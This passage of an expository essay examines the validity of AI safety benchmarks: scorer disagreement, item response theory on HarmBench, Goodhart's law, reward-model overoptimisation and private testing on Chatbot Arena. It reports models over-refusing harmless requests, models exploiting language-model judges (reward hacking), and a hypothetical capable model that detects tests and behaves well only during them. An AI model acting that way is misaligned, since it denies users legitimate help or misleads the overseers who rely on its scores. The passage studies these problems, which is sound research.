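The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked nearly every response unsafe, so it barely distinguished between models. The fall in the unsafe rate from 97.4% to 12% therefore partly reflects an unusually poor scorer, but the other scorers' rates on the same prompts still range from 12% to 45%. No fixed conversion could reconcile the scorers, because HarmEval's gives a much higher average than StrongREJECT's when each scores its own benchmark, but a lower one when both score the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

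Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the influence of scorers and prompts by measuring how much each model's unsafe rate varied across scorers with the prompts fixed, and across prompts with the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. Scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Either change typically moved an unsafe rate by about ten percentage points or more, enough to make one model look better than another, so it hardly matters to someone reading a safety score which effect is larger.

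Other work also finds large effects from scoring. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same safety questions in multiple-choice form, scored by answer extraction, and in open-ended form, scored by a language model. Measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two forms, which Gringras attributes to the measurement and not to the models' underlying safety.

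Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the answers that caused the most disagreement and found that many came from grey areas. When a prompt asked how people can use data breaches to obtain private information, some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others objected only to practical instructions. Scorers also differed over responses that refused a request and then discussed the topic. Because such disagreements are partly about what "harmful" means, a better judging model could apply a definition more consistently but could not settle which definition to use.

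### Agreement on fraud and disagreement on privacy

The same experiment can also test convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks both measure willingness to help with fraud, their fraud scores should agree with each other more than either set agrees with the same benchmark's scores for other harms. Otherwise the fraud scores may reflect a general tendency to comply, or a quirk of the benchmark.

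Fraud passed the test, with an average rank correlation of 0.842 between benchmarks, against 0.813 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also passed, each by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly failed. Privacy failed badly, with a correlation of 0.290 between benchmarks and 0.685 within them. Political campaigning (0.372 against 0.759) and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence (0.387 against 0.719) did nearly as badly.

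With only 13 models, a narrow pass is weak evidence. For a single pair of benchmarks, an observed correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. The data are therefore too imprecise to show that any benchmark measures willingness to help with fraud as distinct from willingness to help with harmful requests generally, but they do show that the benchmarks rank models similarly on concrete harms. The abliterated models probably contribute to this similarity, because a model that refuses almost nothing will rank near the bottom on any kind of request.

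The failures are more informative because the gaps are so large. If a company reports that its model ranks well on privacy, the model may well rank differently in another benchmark's privacy category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the prompts behind two "privacy" scores may cover different things. That would explain the disagreement, but the scores would still be no more comparable.

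### Item response theory and HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a score on a single test reflects a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. They examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford with five tests, four of which seemed likely to measure this tendency.

Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, though they may still measure refusal well among weaker models. Only HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests with a pass rate of 67%, separated the listed models well enough to analyse, so the leaderboard's evidence about differences in refusal comes largely from one test.

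Two models can have the same HarmBench score even if one fails mostly on requests for copyrighted text and the other mostly on requests for dangerous help. Raw results make it hard to tell whether the copyright items test something different or are merely harder. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams, can help distinguish these possibilities.

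In a common version of the theory, each test-taker has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the test-taker passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a pass is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the chance changes around that point. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. With a discrimination of 3, the chances become 95% and 5%. "Ability" here means only a tendency to pass, so a model that refuses every request has a very high ability on a refusal test.

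A computer estimates all these values together from the table of passes and failures. If one trait explains the results, one ability value per model, combined with each item's difficulty and discrimination, should be enough to predict which items each model passes. If there are several traits, giving each model several ability values should improve the predictions.

Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 usable items. Two language models had scored each response, and the researchers counted a pass only if both gave the top mark. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted their statistical models to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each one predicted the hidden part. They repeated this with five random splits. Log-loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting a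 67% chance of a pass every time would score about 0.63.

The best version with one ability scored 0.322, where lower is better. A version with three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, scored 0.258 and did better in all five splits. The typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. Adding abilities without assigning items to them in advance gave about 0.28, so the named groups reflect real differences between the items.

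The result rules out a single ability as a full explanation, but one ability still accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement from 0.63 to 0.258. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from copyright. Without the copyright items, the score was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two. The two-ability version still scored better every time, but by a much smaller margin. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, and at 0.451 and 0.603, respectively, with the ability for copyright.

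Stewart and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that has never seen a song's lyrics can pass without any tendency to refuse. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a developer could raise its model's score by preventing the model from reciting books, without making it any less likely to help with a cyberattack.

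The team also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated overall ability. If one trait drove the results, it shouldn't matter which company built a model. The company mattered on 13 of the 398 items, but only one such item remained when the researchers matched models separately on the three kinds of request. This fits the idea that the overall score mixes traits, but it is weak evidence by itself because the comparison used only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other.

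HarmBench's original scorer or a less strict standard for a pass could plausibly have given different results, since results vary so much between scorers. On the evidence so far, the HarmBench score without the copyright items is a reasonable, if impure, measure of refusal, and a better one than the full score.

### Whether safety benchmarks ought to agree

HarmBench results agree with those of other refusal tests, which supports this modest reading. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated abilities for 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. The estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a similar test, had a correlation of 0.89, which is strong convergent evidence that both measure a tendency to refuse.

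A high score for refusing harmful requests is not evidence of good judgement. Scores on two tests of such refusals had strong negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering requests that sound harmful but are not. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses everything is an extreme case. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar problem with R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scored higher than five of the models did.

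Across all eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities and three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warn that these names are summaries, not validated constructs. The factors may partly reflect scoring methods, because the three groups of benchmarks also differ in type of scorer. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while the two in the contextual-harm group relied on string matching and the two in the truthfulness group used other automated scorers.

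*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked models alike, but safety benchmarks often did not. Some pairs labelled as tests of refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

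Safety benchmarks can be good tests even when their results agree only weakly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that it makes little sense to validate safety benchmarks against each other, because they target different kinds of harm. A model might handle requests about weapons safely but mishandle private information, so two good tests could give it very different scores. Desai and colleagues similarly note that safety concepts may have many dimensions and depend on the setting.

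This objection supports the individual tests but weakens the case for an overall score. If weapons and privacy are separate matters, a user needs to know how a model does on each, and an average will mislead anyone who cares more about one than the other. If most of the tests measure refusal, a developer could also raise the average by making its model refuse more of everything. The objection doesn't apply to tests that claim to measure the same harm, such as the "privacy" categories in the experiment by Khan and Hadfield-Menell.

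### Stable extremes and an unstable middle

The best defence of current benchmarks is that they reliably identify very safe and very unsafe models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under different combinations of prompts and scorer, leaving out the scorer that marked almost everything unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe.

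The abliterated models are particularly good evidence that the benchmarks respond to a real property of models. Someone had altered these models' tendency to refuse, and their scores changed in the expected direction on every test the researchers used. This is close to the evidence one would want under the causal account of validity that Borsboom and colleagues defend. A developer can therefore use almost any of the benchmarks to check whether a change has destroyed a model's refusals.

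However, few decisions are so easy, and models in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One version of a model trained for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions, and a medical model called Meditron3 ranged across six. A hospital choosing between Meditron3 and a similar model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used, even if both benchmarks were based on the same companies' policies.

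It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading commercial models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's standard models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems. Stewart and colleagues included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but only those in one version of one leaderboard, and the newest model dates from November 2025. Desai and colleagues' results held separately for models released before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to old models.

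Scorers could disagree less or more about newer models. If the models refuse every clearly harmful request, scorers will agree more often, but the tests will also saturate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell expect longer explanations, hedged answers and partial help to become more common, and their scorers disagreed most on those kinds of response.

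## What happens when a flawed measure is optimised

Without its copyright items, HarmBench is a reasonable measure of refusal among existing models, but could become a poor one if developers trained models to score well on it. Experiments suggest that optimising an imperfect measure often advances the intended goal at first, though by less than the score indicates, and that further optimisation can reverse the improvement. How much goes wrong, and how soon, depends on why the score and the goal differ.

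### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine regularities, not coincidences. These regularities depend on the institutions that existed when the data were collected, and may fail when a policy changes how people behave. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came about twenty years later.

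The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

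Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less informative when it is optimised. Campbell's law adds that the thing it measures may also get worse, which is close to the argument that misleading scores misdirect AI development. Both laws are generalisations from experience, and neither specifies how much a measure can be optimised before these problems appear.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can weaken the link between a proxy and a goal.

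In the *regressional* mechanism, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a developer tries 100 versions of a model on a short honesty test and releases the top scorer, that version is probably more honest than average, but it probably also got lucky with the questions.

The *extremal* mechanism arises when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a scorer learns to favour length. A model trained against that scorer can then write far more than anyone wants, which the OpenAI researchers had seen in other experiments. A safety benchmark whose scorer rewards warnings could similarly favour a model that buries every answer in them.

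In the *causal* mechanism, someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal, such as improving a model's HarmBench score by stopping it from reciting books. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working system that looked for defects and explained its findings. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the explanations copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

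The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party whose aims differ from the evaluator's. If a regulator approved every model that refused 95% of a known set of requests, a developer who wanted approval could train its model to recognise the wording of those requests and refuse them. A sufficiently capable model could also be the second party if it detected tests and behaved well only during them.

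These mechanisms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional one unavoidable because no measure is exact, but it is the least harmful.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose that a score *S* is the sum of a model's true value *V* and an error *E*, that both are normally distributed and independent, and that the error averages zero. If the average true value is μ, the expected true value of a model that scores *s* is

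E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = μ + (*s* − μ) × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*))

When the true value and the measurement error have equal variance, on average half of a model's apparent gain over the mean is real. If the mean score is 70 and a developer picks a model that scores 82, its expected true value is 76. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, on average a quarter of the gain is real, and the expected true value is 73.

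In both cases, choosing the top scorer is still better than picking a model at random. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 4 and a developer chooses the top scorer out of 100 models. If the error variance equals the variance of the true values, the winner will score about 14 points above average and be about 7 points better than average. A perfect test would have found a model about 10 points better. If the error variance is three times as large, the winner will score about 20 points above average and be about 5 points better.

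The harm from optimising a flawed measure depends on the kind of error. Wahi notes that a constant error does no harm, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Rare but enormous errors are much worse, because if a scorer occasionally gives nonsense an extremely high mark, a developer who tries enough candidates will eventually select nonsense.

### A higher score with lower value

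Optimising a measure can do harm even when the measure has no error. Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between teaching a model to refuse harmful requests (*a*) and teaching it to answer legitimate ones (*b*). The model's value is √*a* + √*b*, so each kind of training has diminishing returns. The benchmark measures *a* perfectly but doesn't measure *b*.

| Measured effort, *a* | Unmeasured effort, *b* | Value, √*a* + √*b* |
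|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the developer starts at *a* = 2, raising the score improves the model until *a* reaches 5, because refusal was the more neglected skill. After that, each unit reduces helpfulness more than it improves refusal. By *a* = 8 the whole improvement is gone, and at *a* = 10 the model is worth about a quarter less than at the start, even though its score has risen fivefold. If the developer had started at *a* = 5, any increase in the score would have made the model worse.

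*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective they give to an AI system omits at least one. The first theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, as *b* does here. The second theorem gives the conditions under which full optimisation lowers total value without limit, whichever attributes the objective includes.

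The theorems make several assumptions:

- More of each attribute is always better.
- Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.
- Nobody revises the objective, and the system pursues it to the limit.

The second theorem also requires that moving far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns help to ensure. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the example above, *b* cannot go below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. If value were *a* + *b*, shifting effort between them would do no damage.

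Language-model training only partly fits these assumptions. A larger model or better data can improve both refusal and helpfulness, and developers do revise their objectives. But stricter models also tend to refuse harmless requests, which is evidence of the trade-off. The theorems therefore show a real danger in training on refusals alone, but they don't predict how much of this training a developer could do before value began to fall.

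### Experiments on reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of rise and fall in 2022. They studied reward models, language models trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, much as they try to raise its score on a benchmark.

Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a chatbot's answers against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers used the gold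 model's scores to check whether the answers had really improved.

The proxy scores kept rising while the gold scores rose and then fell. The researchers expressed the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original:

- Best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

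Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores.

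The main limitation is that the gold model was itself a proxy for people, so the experiments could not capture cases in which human raters prefer an answer that only looks good. The chatbots were also too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, so the researchers warned against extrapolating to more capable systems.

More recent work finds the same pattern with language-model judges, which benchmarks now use. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to mark its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions with physician-written rubrics, and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to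 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On a separate test of scientific questions, the stronger judge's score for the model fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A fixed bias in either judge could not produce this divergence, because it would raise or lower that judge's whole curve without changing its shape. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, though the researchers also found that the model's answers had become more repetitive and template-like. Randomly ignoring 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the scientific questions, ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the decline from 21.5 points to 16.4.

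Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, refine the earlier formulas by including the amount of preference data. They show mathematically that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps very slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer limited by data would have to go from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion to double the gain.

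Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this formula well. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the strongly diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The experiments reweighted or selected saved answers instead of training a chatbot, and nobody has yet tested the formula with human preferences.

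Retraining the reward model on new data helps only temporarily. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines even without a separate reward model, in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences.

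Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-*n* and related methods that found three possible patterns besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Measures that never worked, stopped working or kept working

Some measures are invalid before anyone optimises them. People often invoke Goodhart's law in these cases too, but it describes a relationship that collapses under optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, is probably an example of a measure that was invalid from the start, because the correlation between the proxy reward and the correctness of the answers stayed near zero during training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage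 points lower than before training, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the judge's scores rose together with those of a stronger judge for the first 240 steps, so the first judge was a useful guide to improvement until the model learned to exploit it. Testing that judge only on models that had not been trained against it would not have revealed the problem.

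Other measures remain informative even when developers optimise for them. GSM8K, for example, still measured the leading models' skill at school arithmetic after developers had spent years trying to raise scores on it.

The remedy depends on how the measure is flawed. Users of an invalid measure need to replace it or make a narrower claim. If a measure fails under optimisation, developers can stop optimising earlier or renew the measure. A noisy measure may need only more questions.

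A measure can also lose information without harming the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between two tests but may leave the pupils no worse off. The opposite happens in the example with *a* and *b*, where the score measures *a* perfectly throughout but the model's value eventually falls. Evidence that a score still measures the same property is therefore not evidence that raising it still helps.

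### If every measure is a proxy

Imperfection alone is no reason to abandon a measure. If every measure is a proxy, rejecting all flawed benchmarks because of Goodhart's law would mean rejecting all measurement. Mild optimisation of a flawed measure helps if, among the answers a model already gives, those with higher scores also tend to be more valuable.

This condition has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ*S*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where *S* is the answer's score and λ is the strength of optimisation. The average value of the answers then changes at the rate

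dE[*V*]/dλ = Cov(*V*, *S*)

The covariance between score and value is positive when a model's higher-scoring answers tend to be more valuable. It must be calculated over the answers the model gives at the current strength of optimisation, so it can start positive and turn negative as optimisation increases. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reaches a similar conclusion for the start of training, under simplifying assumptions. Most of the evidence on benchmark validity comes from correlations between different models, which don't establish that the covariance is positive within any one model. A refusal test could rank ten models correctly even if each model's highest-scoring answers were merely evasive.

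Best-of-*n* sampling shows how the benefit of optimisation can reverse. Suppose 49.5% of a model's answers are good (value 1), 49.5% are useless (value 0), and 1% are harmful (value −1) but so persuasive that the scorer ranks them above the good ones. A single answer has an average value of 0.49. Picking the top scorer out of five raises this to 0.87, mostly by avoiding useless answers. With 30 answers the benefit is gone, and with 100 the average is −0.27, because there is usually a harmful answer among them and the scorer always picks it. The scorer is the same throughout, so its quality alone doesn't determine whether optimisation is safe.

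*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning, the effect of a scoring error depends on the starting model and the learning algorithm as well as on the scorer. The paper proposes measures of reward model quality that account for how much harm each error does. These measures usually predict training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but their correlation with those results can still be weak.

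The effect of an imperfect proxy also depends on how far the model may move from its starting point. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), this effect grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty for moving away. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of a highly capable system that pursues a fixed objective in an environment it understands. They prove that avoiding catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals little or nothing about the value of most others. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for ordinary benchmarks.

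They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can convey about their goals, optimising some proxy to some limited degree will do better than not optimising at all. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the degree, so it doesn't show that optimising any particular benchmark will help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer more practical guidance. Small improvements in the score also improve total value if the objective covers the attributes that matter most at the margin and the system doesn't waste resources. People must then revise the objective as conditions change. In the example with *a* and *b*, the developer should reward refusal while *a* is below 5 and begin to reward helpfulness once *a* reaches 5.

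The optimised score keeps rising after value peaks, so the developer needs a second measure, not used in training, to know when to change course. Such a measure can be expensive. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used cost about 20 times as much as the one they trained against, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

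## Whether benchmarks misdirect research

A developer who trains a model against one measure can use a second to check that the model is really improving. A research field has no such routine check. According to the misdirection argument, researchers can therefore spend years raising scores while the properties that matter stay the same or get worse. The argument has four premises:

1. Higher scores earn publications, funding and sales.
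2. Prominent benchmarks omit or misstate what matters.
3. Researchers and developers direct their effort at the scores.
4. The result is worse than an available alternative.

The first three premises show only that benchmarks direct research, which is often why people create them. Calling this misdirection requires the fourth premise, which is the hardest to test because nobody can rerun the history of AI with other benchmarks.

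### The rewards for a high score

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. A critic complained as early as 1995 about "dull papers" reporting small gains from small changes to existing algorithms. Raji and colleagues, who quote that complaint, also describe how sponsors use benchmarks to attract researchers. Between 1993 and 1998, for example, the US government spent more than $6.5 million on a facial-recognition challenge called FERET because the Department of Defense wanted the technology.

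Companies use scores to sell products. In 2021 Microsoft called a high score on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, a milestone "toward general AI". Baidu, the Chinese search company, had earlier cheated on ImageNet to inflate its marketing claims. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that chief executives recite their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

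None of these works measures how much a score adds to sales or funding, and investors may partly be responding to quality, since better models tend to score higher. But Baidu's cheating is good evidence for the premise, because a company would be unlikely to risk a scandal for a score it thought worthless.

### The limits of ImageNet and GLUE

Raji and colleagues examined ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which researchers often treated as tests of general ability in vision and language, respectively. GLUE's designers collected 30 task proposals from colleagues and chose among them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing. In every task they kept, the model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the tasks don't systematically cover skills such as handling negation. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each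 came from China and India. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that 120 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's main competition are dog breeds.

Such gaps become serious when people take the scores as evidence of language understanding or of progress toward general AI. They would matter little if people claimed only that a model could classify English sentences or recognise the objects in ImageNet. Raji and colleagues accept that the benchmarks are useful, but they want researchers to tie each one to a specific task and to study broader abilities with audits, error analysis and systematically designed test items. Their evidence strongly supports the second premise as a criticism of how people describe scores, but it doesn't establish that the methods that won on ImageNet were the wrong ones.

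Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue more broadly that every metric is a proxy and that most favour the short term. In one of their examples, a study searched medical records for predictors of stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest, because the records captured who used health care rather than who had strokes. Another example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which took the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. These cases make it plausible that benchmarks misdirect AI research, but they are not direct evidence that this happens.

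### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

People change their work to suit a target. When the English health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, and others kept patients queuing in ambulances. Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Raji and colleagues write that because chess was AI's favourite test in the 1960s, researchers concentrated on searching ever deeper through possible moves and neglected other problems and approaches.

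The most detailed modern evidence concerns Chatbot Arena. Users of this website type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

The site converts these strengths to a scale on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes.

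In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. When a company picks the highest score from many versions, that score is partly due to luck.

How much companies gain from this is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates from simulation: about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and about 50 points from testing 20. They can't both describe the same simulation, because the expected highest score rises with the number of versions. LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. If scores are normally distributed,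 a 100-point gain from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 versions requires one of about 27.

LMArena itself estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each give a boost of about 11 points, which shrinks as new users vote. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could produce a boost of about this size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average.

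Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from the noise until new votes correct it.

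In a second trial, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between. This gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The choice of version matters more to the misdirection argument than the points gained by luck, because new votes will correct the score but won't change which version the company released. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and that a clear lead on the Arena can decide which one becomes the official model.

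Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the testing was fair. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, while LMArena says that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. LMArena promised to state this explicitly. It also promised that if a company has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

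The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about how much of the site's data open models received. LMArena objected that the share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% as the share for fully open-source models only, and a separate 29.7% for models whose weights are public but which are not fully open. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Whether or not the rules were fair, Meta's 27 versions are strong evidence that a large company will put considerable effort into a single score.

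### Training on Arena data

A company that takes part in many Arena votes also collects many users' prompts and can train on them. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They tested each version on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

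| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may not reflect better models in general. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because it has fixed questions and no human voters. ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with Arena rankings, but that figure comes from models that had not been trained this way. The correlation might weaken under such training, so the gain on the real leaderboard is uncertain.

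The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence that the model did not improve. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model can become better at answering everyday requests without learning more facts. Arena prompts come from real people, so training on them may help a model serve similar users. Arena users are not typical of all users, though. In one sample of 33,000 prompts, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Some of the benefit may also come from repetition, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025.

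The experiment shows that a low-effort change in training data can greatly raise a score, which makes it easy for developers to focus on raising scores. It doesn't show whether that work is wasted.

### Capability scores and safety scores

Safety researchers also compete for publications and grants, so the same incentives could affect their work. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing*, the paper that popularised the term, suggests this can happen when companies report whichever safety scores rise with capability for good publicity, when researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, or when people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety.

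To find out which benchmarks allow this, the researchers measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark would not count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then model *i* has

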